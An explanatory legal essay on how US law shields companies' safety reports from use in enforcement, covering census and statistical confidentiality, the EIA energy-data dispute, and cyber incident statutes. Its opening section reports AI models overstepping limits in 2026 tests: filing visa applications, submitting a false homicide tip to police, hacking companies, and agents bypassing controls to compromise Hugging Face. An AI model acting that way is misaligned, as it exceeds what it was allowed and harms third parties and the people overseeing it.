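# Statutory Protection of Safety Disclosures from Use in Enforcement

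## How a safety report can be used against the company that files it

Statutory protection of safety disclosures limits what officials, courts and private parties may do with a company's own account of a danger. A safety disclosure is information about a hazard, a failure, a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) or a dangerous capability, which a company gives to a government body or another recipient so that people can prevent harm. The company usually learns of the problem first, and others can act only if it tells them, but its report may also be the best evidence against it.

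Legislatures have dealt with this conflict industry by industry, with separate rules for aviation, official statistics, health care and cybersecurity. These rules date from different periods and protect different things. US law has no general rule that prevents safety reports from being used in enforcement. In the autumn of 2026, this gap became a practical problem for companies developing artificial intelligence (AI).

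### Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told the US State Department that a model under test had filed visa applications through the public form on the department's website. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, cite a State Department official's count of 19 non-immigrant applications in August and one in May. The department processed none of them, and the official said that no one had hacked its systems. MeriTalk, citing The New York Times, described all 20 as incomplete.

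The other incident concerned a Philadelphia police website that collects tips on unsolved killings. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. On 18 July it sent a message written as if by someone who remembered a person "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The site flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. According to a police statement reported in the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

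On 9 October, Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorted the behaviour into four categories, one of them the submission of sensitive forms on real websites, and judged the real-world impact minimal. Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Their anonymity lasted less than a day, because the Philadelphia police issued a statement and the State Department official spoke to reporters.

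The official answer came from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials that President Trump had set up on 4 October to coordinate AI policy. Its leaders said that notifying the government and repairing the damage "is not optional". They told all AI companies to report incidents immediately and to "fully cooperate with federal and state law enforcement authorities". Curi and colleagues noted that the leaders had not made clear what penalties or enforcement a company would face for staying silent. Their full statement also contains no promise about how the government would use the reports.

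That omission matters because of who leads the task force. One of its leaders, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, is Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. The FTC was already running an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, as CNA reported in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Any of these developers that reports to the task force is therefore reporting to a man whose agency is investigating it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, seems to want the government both to police companies and to hear from them openly. In one October interview, he said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that its dialogue with companies must be "candid and comprehensive".

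It is doubtful that AI developers have a general legal duty to report safety problems. A report is mandatory if a statute or regulation requires the company to file it, and voluntary otherwise. In a September explainer, CNA found no federal law aimed specifically at AI developers and no broad duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Some narrower duties exist. Public companies must disclose material cybersecurity incidents to investors, every state has a data-breach law, and California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess certain risks. The accord that AI chief executives signed at the White House in late September is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting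 on 15 October, and that one of its leaders, Emil Michael, was to build a reporting system for the labs.

Officials called the reports compulsory although no statute required them. Besides creating uncertainty, this puts the companies at a disadvantage. A legislature that requires companies to report can specify in the same act how officials may use the reports, but a statement by four officials cannot bind a state prosecutor or a judge.

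### Who can use the sentence "we knew this in July"

An opponent can use a dated admission in a company's safety report to argue that the company knew of a risk before a later incident. Anthropic reported that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during tests. It wrote that it began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day and sent out notices on 27 July. Nineteen visa applications followed in August. Anthropic had stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, learned of the homicide tip only in late September, and considers the October cases much less severe. An opponent would still argue that from 24 July the company knew its test models could act on real systems.

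The agency that receives the report can use the date to measure delay. It can also demand repairs or refer the matter to prosecutors. Not knowing about an incident is only a partial defence, because a company can be faulted for slow detection as well as slow reporting. The Philadelphia police knew that Anthropic had not found the tip until September, but they still called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

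Other agencies can use the same sentence to enforce their own laws. The FTC pursues deceptive business practices, so a developer that praised its safeguards in August could face a claim if the report shows it knew in July that they had failed. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to determine without unreasonable delay whether a cybersecurity incident they have discovered is material to investors, and to disclose it within four business days of determining that it is. If the report shows that a company discovered an incident in July, the commission may ask why it did not disclose the incident until September.

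A prosecutor could use the sentence as evidence of the company's state of mind. Many crimes require proof that the accused acted knowingly or recklessly, and the Justice Department, as CNA put it, could argue that a developer knowingly or recklessly allowed its system's misconduct. The Philadelphia tip shows why knowledge matters. Pennsylvania makes it a misdemeanour to give police information about an offence when the giver knows he has none, and Geo News observed in *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) that the statute refers to "a person". A model is probably not one, and Anthropic did not know of the tip when its model sent it. If the company had known in July that its models were filing false tips and had let the tests continue, a prosecutor would have a much stronger argument about any filed in August.

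Prosecutors and regulators can use a safety report as a lead to other evidence, then use that evidence against the company. Lawyers call this derivative use. The authorities obtain the other evidence by subpoena, an enforceable order to produce documents or give testimony, and they need little to justify one. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand information from a company merely to satisfy itself that the company is obeying the law, as long as the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant. The person drafting the subpoena can learn from the safety report which month, test and team to ask about.

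State attorneys general have such powers too, and one incident can lead to much broader scrutiny, as it did for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its agents had bypassed internal controls and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around 1 October. The California Department of Justice, in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into incidents and risks involving the company's models, well beyond the event OpenAI had described. Attorneys general from 15 other states, led by Iowa's, sought information about the same hack. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose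 systems, unless a third party oversaw it.

OpenAI's disclosures do not fully explain the subpoena, because Hugging Face, the victim, could have gone to the authorities itself. A subpoena is also not a finding of guilt, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. And disclosure has some value as a defence. When CBS News asked for a response for *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, OpenAI's spokesman cited the company's notices to affected organisations and its published findings as evidence of good conduct.

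People harmed by the incident can sue, and in a negligence case they must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The hardest part is often proving that it knew of the danger. In the US, they can seek this proof through discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery covers relevant documents even if they cannot be used at trial, so a plaintiff can obtain the report, the drafts and the engineers' messages from July.

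Admissibility is the separate question of whether the judge will let the jury see the document. Courts generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts, but the Federal Rules of Evidence exempt a party's own statement when the opponent offers it. The plaintiff can therefore read "we knew this in July" to the jury, while the company will usually struggle to introduce its own report as proof that it behaved responsibly. Another federal rule bars plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, but some federal appeals courts have declined to extend it to the investigation that led to the repairs.

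A company might hope to protect its report through privilege, a rule that lets a holder refuse to produce information in a legal proceeding or keeps it out of evidence. The familiar attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client, but not the underlying facts. Most federal appeals courts also hold that a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to the government gives up the privilege against everyone else, so plaintiffs can obtain a legal analysis that the company sent to a regulator.

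Journalists and competitors can request the report under public-records laws without filing a lawsuit. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request an agency's documents without giving a reason, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. States have similar laws for bodies such as city police departments. A reporter would publish the July date, and the plaintiffs' lawyers would read the article. A rival could request the same file to learn how the company tests its models and where they fail, or to show it to customers.

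### Why a company cannot simply refuse

An individual who faced these risks could decline to speak, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects a person from having to testify against himself in a criminal case. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors can compel the testimony anyway only if they do not use it, or any evidence derived from it, against the witness. If they later prosecute the witness, they must prove that their evidence came from an independent source.

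Companies have no Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), an officer of a supplier refused to produce its papers to a grand jury investigating the tobacco trade. The Supreme Court reasoned that because a corporation owes its existence to the state, the state may inquire how it has used its powers. It held that an officer cannot withhold the corporation's documents on the ground that they would incriminate it. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), Randy Braswell, the sole shareholder of two small companies, argued that handing over their records would incriminate him personally. The Court ordered him, by five votes to four, to produce them because he held them on the companies' behalf, but it barred prosecutors from telling a jury that he in particular had delivered them. An engineer at an AI company may refuse to answer questions that would incriminate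 her, but neither she nor her employer can use the Fifth Amendment to withhold the company's logs.

A company can try to negotiate protection for its report. An agency may sign a confidentiality agreement, and a judge may order the parties to a lawsuit to keep documents confidential. These arrangements bind only the people they cover. The official who made the agreement may leave, another agency may never have joined it, and an outsider injured by the product has not agreed to anything. Protection against all of them has to come from a legislature.

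### Five protections for a report

Legislatures have used five main devices. A *purpose limit*, which lawyers also call a legal firewall, confines information to the purpose for which the government collected it and bars its use in other proceedings. Official statistics are the standard example. A statistical office may add the July incident to a national total but may not give the company's answers to a prosecutor.

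A *use bar*, which appears in cyber incident law, is looser. The regulator may read the report and act on the danger, but may not rely on the report itself to regulate or penalise the company that filed it. Unless the bar also covers derivative use, meaning the use of evidence found through the report, the regulator can subpoena the July logs and build the same case from them. A human witness gets this protection under *Kastigar*, but a company has it only if the statute provides it.

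Under a *sanction waiver*, an agency can still find and record that a company broke a rule, but it imposes no penalty because the company reported the violation. Aviation regulators have long relied on this. *Privilege*, which covers hospitals' safety reviews in some circumstances, is designed for litigation and mainly hinders plaintiffs. A *public-records exemption* lets an agency refuse requests from journalists and competitors, but it does not by itself stop a plaintiff from obtaining the same document from the company in discovery.

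All five protect the report or, in the case of the sanction waiver, reward the act of reporting. Conduct immunity instead removes liability for the harmful act itself. For instance, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 shields makers of vaccines and other emergency countermeasures from most lawsuits over injuries those products cause, whether or not the maker reported anything. The Act makes an exception for wilful misconduct.

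Suppose the false tip in Philadelphia had reached detectives and they had arrested an innocent man. If a statute made Anthropic's notice to the police privileged, he could not show the notice to a jury, but he could still sue, question the engineers and ask for the transcript of the test. If a statute gave Anthropic conduct immunity, he would lose even if he had the transcript. Clayton said of AI companies whose products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". A government can apply that principle and still protect the report, but it cannot also grant conduct immunity.

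The sanction waiver comes closest to excusing the conduct itself, since it spares the company a punishment. But it waives only the penalty of the agency that offers it, so the man in Philadelphia would keep his claim.

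## Data that may be used only for statistics

Data collected for official statistics has the strictest limits on use in US law. A statistical office needs truthful answers from thousands of companies but makes no decisions about any one of them, so it can promise that nobody will use an answer against the company that gave it. Statutes now back that promise, but energy companies got this protection only after the Justice Department had forced the government's energy statisticians to withdraw the promise.

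Those statisticians work for the Energy Information Administration (EIA), part of the Department of Energy. Before a company fills in a survey form, EIA gives it a written pledge. EIA's *Annual Report on Implementation of CIPSEA* (2019) reproduces the wording used for most surveys in 2018. In it, EIA promises to use the answers only for statistics and not to disclose them in identifiable form without the company's consent. EIA also tells the company that any employee or contractor who wilfully discloses its answers faces jail, a fine or both. Eleven surveys carried a pledge that year, on subjects such as gasoline prices, uranium production and natural gas in underground storage.

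Under the pledge, the staff may not use a company's figures, or let anyone else use them, to decide whether to inspect, fine or sue it.

EIA allows only people who have taken its confidentiality training to see the forms. They must recertify every year, and EIA keeps a list of their names. The 2018 list had 574 people, 446 of whom worked for contractors that collected the data, processed them or ran the computers. The criminal penalties apply to contractors' staff as well as officials. Before EIA publishes a table, it also adjusts the totals where a reader might work out one company's figures.

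A pledge on its own does not stop outsiders from demanding the forms. That takes a statute, and census law has the strongest one.

### Census forms and the company's own copy

Statisticians promised to keep companies' answers secret before Congress did. The statistician Walter Willcox recalled in 1914 that, early in the twentieth century, the secretary of commerce and labor ordered the Census Bureau to show manufacturers' returns to the Bureau of Corporations, which investigated monopolies. By his account, the census director refused because companies had answered under a pledge of secrecy, and the cabinet backed him. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer 2009), a history drawn largely from government archives, quotes the passage.

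Congress wrote the pledge into the 1909 law for the next census. Officials could use a company's information only for statistical purposes, could publish nothing that identified an establishment, and could show individual reports only to sworn census employees. Section 9(a) of Title 13, the present census law, keeps these rules in nearly the same words, as OpenJurist's *13 USC 9* shows. An employee who wrongfully discloses census information can go to prison for up to five years. Congress suspended the rules during the Second World War and later restored them.

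The 1909 rules protected businesses, but individuals had only a proclamation by President Taft assuring them that the census had nothing to do with enforcing any law. During the First World War, officials argued that the proclamation had no legal force and used people's census answers to find men who had not registered for the draft.

In the 1950s the FTC wanted census returns for antitrust investigations. Edwin Goldfield, then an assistant director of the Census Bureau, recalled decades later that FTC staff brought him a list of companies and asked for their files. He refused and suggested that they copy the blank census form, put the FTC's name on it and send it out themselves. They told him this would not work because companies answered the Census Bureau honestly only when they felt safe, whereas an FTC form would be "like asking them to testify against themselves". The promise of confidentiality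 had made the returns credible, which is why the FTC wanted to use them in court.

The FTC then found that the bureau sent companies a spare blank for keeping a copy of their answers. It could not get the originals, so it subpoenaed the copies. Beatrice Foods challenged this and won in one federal appeals court, but the St. Regis Paper Company lost in another. The FTC had been investigating St. Regis since 1956, and in 1959 it moved to fine the company $100 a day for missing documents. By April 1960 the company had handed over everything except its copies of its 1958 census reports.

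In *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (1961) the Supreme Court ordered the company, by six votes to three, to hand over its own copies of its census reports too. Justice Tom Clark reasoned that Congress had restricted how officials could use the reports they received, but had not mentioned copies in a company's files. Clark's papers, which Anderson and Seltzer examined, suggest that the justices thought the census question minor. Clark, a former antitrust lawyer and attorney general, gave it one page of an eight-page memorandum and spent the rest on the company's obstruction and the fines. Chief Justice Earl Warren replied that the FTC could get the same information "through spade work". Justice Hugo Black dissented. The census form had ruled out use for "taxation, investigation, or regulation", and he thought that this had to bind every part of the government that taxed, investigated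 or regulated.

There is some evidence that the case damaged the census, but it is thin. In June 1961, six months before the ruling, the census director, Richard Scammon, wrote to an assistant attorney general that a few of the bureau's basic series now lacked reports from some of its largest companies. He was urging the Justice Department to stop subpoenaing copies of census reports, and he gave no numbers. His explanation of the harm is more persuasive than his evidence. The bureau wanted figures quickly, before the auditors had finished and without a lawyer's review, but a company that expects its form to be used in court will show it to a lawyer first.

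Congress held hearings in 1962. Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, wanted to go further than the Supreme Court and open the original returns to antitrust enforcers. He said that the administration of justice should not become a game of "blind man's buff" between departments of one government. Congress rejected his view, and on 15 October President Kennedy signed an amendment protecting the copies that companies keep of their census returns. No agency may require a company to produce these copies, except the secretary of commerce for census purposes. The copies are "immune from legal process", and nobody may use them for any purpose in a lawsuit or an administrative proceeding without the company's consent.

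The amendment protects the form and its copies, so investigators can no longer use them as a convenient admission. The FTC can still get the facts by subpoenaing the sales ledgers used to prepare the form.

*Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982) applied the law to requesters who did not want to punish anyone. Essex County in New Jersey and the city of Denver believed that the 1980 census had missed some of their residents. Essex County used FOIA to request the bureau's address list for the county, and Denver sought similar records through discovery in a lawsuit. They argued that the law protected only respondents' identities, which an address list need not reveal. A unanimous Supreme Court held that Congress had protected the raw data themselves, whether or not a record named anyone. The Court rejected Essex County's request because FOIA exempts records that another statute specifically shields, and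 it treated the same census provisions as a privilege against Denver's discovery request.

The Court followed the text closely in both 1961 and 1982, but the text at issue in 1961 did not mention a company's own copies, while the provisions at issue in 1982 plainly covered the bureau's records.

### The energy data dispute

Oil companies had already seen a weaker promise of confidentiality fail. In the 1950s the Bureau of Mines collected their production figures through voluntary surveys, and the form had a box for companies that did not want their figures disclosed. In 1957, after the Suez crisis had raised gasoline prices, Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked for the files for an antitrust case. The bureau's director, Marling Ankeny, objected that a few firms accounted for most production, so the statistics would be worthless if one large company stopped reporting. The Interior Department,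 which ran the bureau, granted Brownell's request despite the objection.

The Justice Department relied on the Federal Reports Act of 1942, which let one agency pass confidential information to another if the recipient had its own power, backed by criminal penalties, to collect that information. Antitrust lawyers said that their subpoena power met this condition, and the government's statistical coordinators found that they had no authority to stop them. One coordinator, Peyton Stapp, wrote in 1958 that the fewer people who knew about the case, the better. The argument did not apply to the Census Bureau's forms because Title 13 protected them by name.

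EIA inherited the problem along with its reporting duties. Congress had told it to support the Energy Department's regulatory work as well as compile statistics, and companies had to answer most of its surveys. In 1979, eight of the largest energy producers challenged an order to file a detailed financial report (*Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy*, U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, 1979). They lost, and the U.S. Supreme Court (1981) declined to hear their appeal. Justice Lewis Powell dissented, noting that the department released such data on request to antitrust enforcers, who might obtain information that legal safeguards would have kept from them in an antitrust case.

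In 1980, EIA published a formal policy to reassure companies. Under it, EIA would, with a few exceptions, give identifiable data to agencies outside the Energy Department only for statistical purposes. Other parts of the department, Congress, and congressional auditors could still see the data, and the public could request whatever FOIA did not exempt. The National Research Council's *Private Lives and Public Policies* (1993), which compared the policy to a leaky dike, gives the fullest account of what happened next.

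The Justice Department challenged EIA's policy in 1990. Cold weather in December 1989 had pushed up the price of heating oil, and gasoline prices rose after Iraq invaded Kuwait the following August. The department's Antitrust Division opened investigations into both increases and asked EIA for data on prices and production, including records of named companies. EIA offered totals but refused to provide the company records. It argued that the request met none of the conditions in its policy, that it had told companies about the policy, and that violating it would make future data less complete and accurate. Other agencies had accepted these limits, but the Antitrust Division did not.

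After long negotiations the dispute went to the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that gives legal opinions to the whole executive branch. The request for the data had come from another part of the same department. On 20 March 1991 the office concluded that the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 required EIA to hand over the company data. EIA had to give data to any federal agency that requested it for official use, which could include the "enforcement of Federal law", as EIA later told companies that filed its electricity surveys.

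The Office of Legal Counsel had long presumed that federal agencies may share information with each other. Its *Applicability of Trade Secrets Act to Intragovernmental Exchange of Regulatory Information* (1999) restates this presumption, quoting the office's 1985 opinion on shipping records. Congress can restrict this sharing only through legislation that "leaves no doubt" about its intent. Under this test, a general ban on disclosing trade secrets probably stops an agency from publishing a company's data but not from giving them to a prosecutor. EIA had no statute that met the test. It had only its own policy, and the office read an energy statute as an order to disclose.

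The Office of Legal Counsel's 2010 opinion, *Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act*, concluded that the 2001 counterterrorism law did not give investigators access to protected census records. The office thus reached opposite results for two statistical agencies, mainly because Congress had given the Census Bureau an explicit confidentiality statute.

The 1991 ruling affected the promise more than the investigations. The Energy Department appealed to the president's counsel, C. Boyden Gray, who sympathised but would not recommend that the president make the Justice Department withdraw its request. After months of further bargaining, the Justice Department closed both investigations. It had received some totals but no company-specific data, and it maintained that it was entitled to such data and would ask again if it needed them.

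In August 1991 EIA wrote to about 25,000 survey respondents to tell them its policy had changed. By January 1992 it had received about 50 letters and 200 telephone calls with complaints or inquiries, roughly one for every hundred letters sent. By the end of 1992 it could see no effect on how completely or how promptly companies responded.

This is the best evidence on what companies do when the government withdraws a promise to use their data only for statistics, and it does not support EIA's warning. But it is a weak test. Most of the surveys were mandatory, so companies could not easily stop answering, and counts of late or missing forms do not show whether companies became less candid in the figures they reported. No company had yet seen its own data used against it. The National Research Council thought the real test would come if EIA handed over identifiable data and the trade press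 reported it.

EIA also had to compile its own lists of companies, at considerable cost, because it could not guarantee confidentiality and other statistical agencies therefore would not share theirs. Companies that had studied the 1980 policy before answering had reason to feel deceived, since the change applied to information they had already supplied. EIA had asked Congress for a protective statute more than once, without success.

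### What Congress enacted in 2002

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) became law in 2002, and Congress re-enacted it in the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018. Before CIPSEA, more than 70 federal agencies and units produced statistics under various laws, some of which protected data strongly and some not at all, according to the White House's *Implementation Guidance for Title V of the E-Government Act* (2006). CIPSEA set a common minimum level of protection and left stronger laws such as Title 13 in place.

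The Act's protections depend on two definitions. A statistical purpose is describing, estimating or analysing the characteristics of groups without identifying the people or organisations in them, or developing methods that support this work. A nonstatistical purpose is any other use of identifiable data, including administrative, regulatory, law enforcement and court uses that affect the "rights, privileges, or benefits" of a particular respondent. The 2002 text in the White House archive also classes release under FOIA as a nonstatistical purpose, so journalists cannot obtain the data through public-records requests, just as prosecutors cannot obtain it by asking the agency.

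CIPSEA protects information that an agency collects under a pledge of confidentiality and for exclusively statistical purposes. Officials and contractors may use this information only for statistics and may not disclose it in identifiable form for any other purpose. If an agency wants to be able to use the information for regulation, it must tell respondents so, and CIPSEA does not cover that survey.

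Under the current text on govinfo, the main exception allows disclosure if the respondent gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves, and no other law prohibits it. The text also allows the agency to give a respondent's answers to law enforcement to prosecute it for submitting false statistical information, but truthful answers stay protected even if they are embarrassing.

An official or contractor who wilfully makes a disclosure they know is illegal commits a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The clause does not cover careless leaks. It was still in the US Code on 31 August 2026, when CustomsMobile last checked for updates. Enforcing it would be awkward in a dispute like that of 1991, because the Justice Department, which wanted EIA's data, would also decide whether to prosecute an official who supplied them.

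Congress responded directly to the 1991 opinion. Under a clause that FindLaw reproduces, nobody may use specified energy statutes to obtain, in identifiable form and for nonstatistical purposes, data that EIA collected under a pledge of confidentiality and designated as exclusively statistical. Those statutes include three sections of the Federal Energy Administration Act, the law the Office of Legal Counsel had relied on. The clause seems clear enough to satisfy the office, which requires legislation that leaves no doubt.

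The clause protects only the surveys that EIA chooses to put under it. EIA's web page on its electricity surveys still described the 1991 opinion in October 2004, almost two years after CIPSEA passed, and none of the 11 surveys under the pledge in 2018 was an electricity survey. Because an agency may collect some data under CIPSEA and other data under ordinary rules, a company has to check the pledge on each form.

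CIPSEA also does not protect the copy of a form that a company keeps in its own files. It restricts agencies and the people who work for them. On the reasoning of *St. Regis*, a regulator could still subpoena that copy from an energy company, although it could not subpoena a company's copy of a census form, which Congress protected in 1962.

Anderson and Seltzer doubted that the Act would hold if officials attacked it for a sufficiently important public purpose. Their history supports this doubt, since presidents' lawyers and the courts had generally shown little interest in statistical confidentiality when something else was at stake, although Congress had usually supported it once the dispute became public. The government's statistical policy office also sits low in the White House budget office, and an attorney general can override its objections.

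### What the agency gives up

A statistical agency gets candid answers by giving up the power to act on them. The National Research Council defended this arrangement with a principle called functional separation. Under this principle, regulators should collect the information they need to act against particular companies, and they may pass it to statisticians for use in totals. A statistical agency should never release identifiable information for enforcement, whatever its source.

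Celler objected that one part of the government could hold proof of a violation while another part searched for it. The FTC's chairman, Edward Howrey, had complained in 1953 that his agency had to either collect information the Census Bureau already held or go without it. Companies may also have to answer similar questions twice. The council replied that enforcers would gain relatively little, because they would use the data mainly to choose which companies to investigate, while the country could lose reliable economic statistics. Enforcers in the 1950s plainly thought the gain was larger. But they wanted the census answers because companies believed it was safe to give them, and routine use in court would soon have ended that belief.

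Even totals can reveal an individual company's data. One or two large plants may account for most of a business statistic, especially for a single state or region. If only two companies contribute to a total, each can subtract its own number to learn the other's. Agencies therefore mask some totals, and by 1993 they had released almost no files of individual business records, even without names. Statisticians can publish less about industries with fewer firms, which would matter for an industry as concentrated as frontier AI.

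This restriction does the most harm when a form reveals a danger. Suppose an operator's weekly return to EIA showed an unexplained fall in its underground gas, large enough to suggest a leak. EIA's staff could ask the operator to check the figure, because accuracy is part of their job, and could include the loss in a regional total. They could not name the site to a safety inspector or to people living nearby unless the operator consented, and an operator hiding a leak would have good reason to refuse. The restriction is tolerable for gas storage because operators must also report serious incidents to the federal pipeline safety regulator, which may act on what it learns.

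## Cyber incident laws that bar regulators from using reports

A statistical office can keep a company's answers from regulators because it never has to act on any single answer, but a cybersecurity agency has to act on individual reports. If intruders enter one electricity company through a flaw in its remote-access software, the agency has to warn other companies that use the same software, sometimes within hours. Congress therefore allowed these reports to be shared within the government but restricted how officials may use them, in a 2015 statute on voluntary sharing and a 2022 statute on mandatory reports. Each statute contains a use bar, but a qualification in the 2015 bar could make it useless to a company that has broken a rule.

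### What companies may share under the 2015 Act

Lawyers usually call the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 "CISA 2015" to distinguish it from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that receives cyber reports.

The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2024) defines the two kinds of information the Act covers. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. A defensive measure is something that detects, prevents or reduces a threat, such as a filter that blocks an attacker's messages. Any company may share both kinds with the government or another company for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would forbid it. The company must first remove personal information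 that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Sharing is voluntary, and a federal agency may not make a contract or grant depend on it.

The definitions fit hacking well but other dangers poorly. The weaknesses that OpenAI's agents exploited at Hugging Face would count as indicators. The false homicide tip in Philadelphia probably would not, because Claude filled in a public form without defeating any security control. *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, warned that companies cannot tell which AI problems the Act covers. Homeland Security's guidance, updated in November 2025, does not mention AI. The uncertainty now has practical consequences because the White House has created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI models find. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*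 (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein advised companies to check whether the Act protects what they send there.

Nobody can sue a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator or defensive measure in the way the Act permits. A company that shares this information with the government by email, web form or automated feed generally has to use the Homeland Security channel. The U.S. Code makes exceptions for follow-up messages about an indicator already shared and for a regulated company's messages to its federal regulator about a threat.

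The protection covers only the act of sharing information. If a bank shares details of an intrusion, a customer cannot sue it for doing so but can still sue it for the weak security that let the intruder in.

Sharing an indicator under the Act also does not waive any privilege, as volunteering a document to the government otherwise can. Agencies must withhold the indicator from people who request it under FOIA or state public-records laws. Federal officials may use it only for listed purposes, most of which concern security or threats to life. The list also includes prosecuting hacking, fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It does not limit prosecutions to outsiders, so an employee of the company that shared the information could be charged.

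### The word "lawful"

The U.S. Code separately bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using shared information to regulate a company's "lawful activities" or what it does to comply with mandatory standards. Regulating includes bringing an enforcement action.

CNAS described the protection more broadly, writing that nobody can use shared information against companies in regulatory proceedings. The word "lawful" makes that doubtful. Suppose a company shares the method an intruder used, and its description shows that it had stored customer records unencrypted, in breach of a state regulation. The storage was unlawful, so on a literal reading the state may use the description to fine the company. Only a company that complied with the rules would be sure of protection, and it has much less to fear from enforcement. The company in this example has a good argument that the literal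 reading gives the mention of enforcement actions almost no effect, since regulators seldom bring them against lawful conduct, but a cautious lawyer would not advise a client to rely on it.

The Act does not restrict the government's use of a disclosure that a company makes by another lawful route, even if it repeats the shared information word for word. If a bank sends an indicator through the Homeland Security channel and then describes the same intrusion in a notice to its supervisor, the supervisor can use the notice.

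Regulators with specific authority over cybersecurity may use shared information to "inform the development or implementation of regulations" for information systems. If 40 hospitals share indicators showing that intruders entered through the same unpatched device, such a regulator can write a rule requiring every hospital to patch it, and can later fine a hospital that ignores the rule. The reports do not lead to a penalty for the original lapse. "Development" clearly covers this kind of rule-writing, but the meaning of "implementation" is less clear, because regulators implement a rule partly by deciding whom to inspect.

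Congress has already let the Act lapse. The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026).

### Mandatory reports under CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires organisations in sectors such as energy, finance, health care and information technology to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. They must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was too small to report. They must also send updates until they have resolved the incident.

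The reports will contain much of the information an enforcer would want. The rule CISA proposed in 2024, reproduced in its *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024), would require a company to report when the incident began, when the company detected it, which vulnerabilities the intruders exploited and what defences were in place, and to assess how well its response worked. Within 24 hours of receiving a report, CISA must make the information available to the appropriate federal agencies, some of which regulate the company that filed the report. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, coordinates security for the health sector and enforces the federal health privacy rules.

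The use bar therefore has to restrain officials who have already read the report. No federal, state, local or tribal government may use information about the incident "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency" to regulate the company's activities, including through an enforcement action. The U.S. Code does not limit this bar to lawful activities, so CIRCIA covers the unencrypted records that may fall outside the 2015 Act. As in the 2015 Act, regulators with specific authority over cybersecurity may still use the reports to inform new rules.

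A second clause bars anyone from obtaining the report in discovery, introducing it as evidence or otherwise using it in a proceeding before any federal, state or local court or regulatory body. The same protection covers drafts, messages and other records the company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. Nobody can sue the company merely for filing a report, filing does not waive privilege, and reports are exempt from public-records laws.

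This clause protects against plaintiffs and prosecutors as well as regulators. Officials may use a report to investigate and prosecute an offence arising out of the incident, but prosecutors cannot show the report to the jury. They must prove the offence with other evidence, which the report may have helped them find.

CIRCIA leaves records other than the report open to discovery. A message an engineer wrote on the night of the intrusion to help restore the system is not protected, even if the company later copies it into the report. The proposed rule would also require companies to keep such records for at least two years after the last required report. These include system logs, forensic images, messages exchanged with the attacker and any forensic report on the incident, including one by an outside firm. Companies would have to store the records so that they could lawfully share them,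 including in response to a government request, and the records could then serve as evidence in a case that does not rely on the protected report.

### When a regulator accepts the report

A regulator may use a CISA report to regulate a company if it expressly allows companies to satisfy its own reporting rule by filing with CISA. Without this exception to the use bar, a regulator that accepted the CISA form to spare companies a second filing would lose the use of information it could otherwise have demanded.

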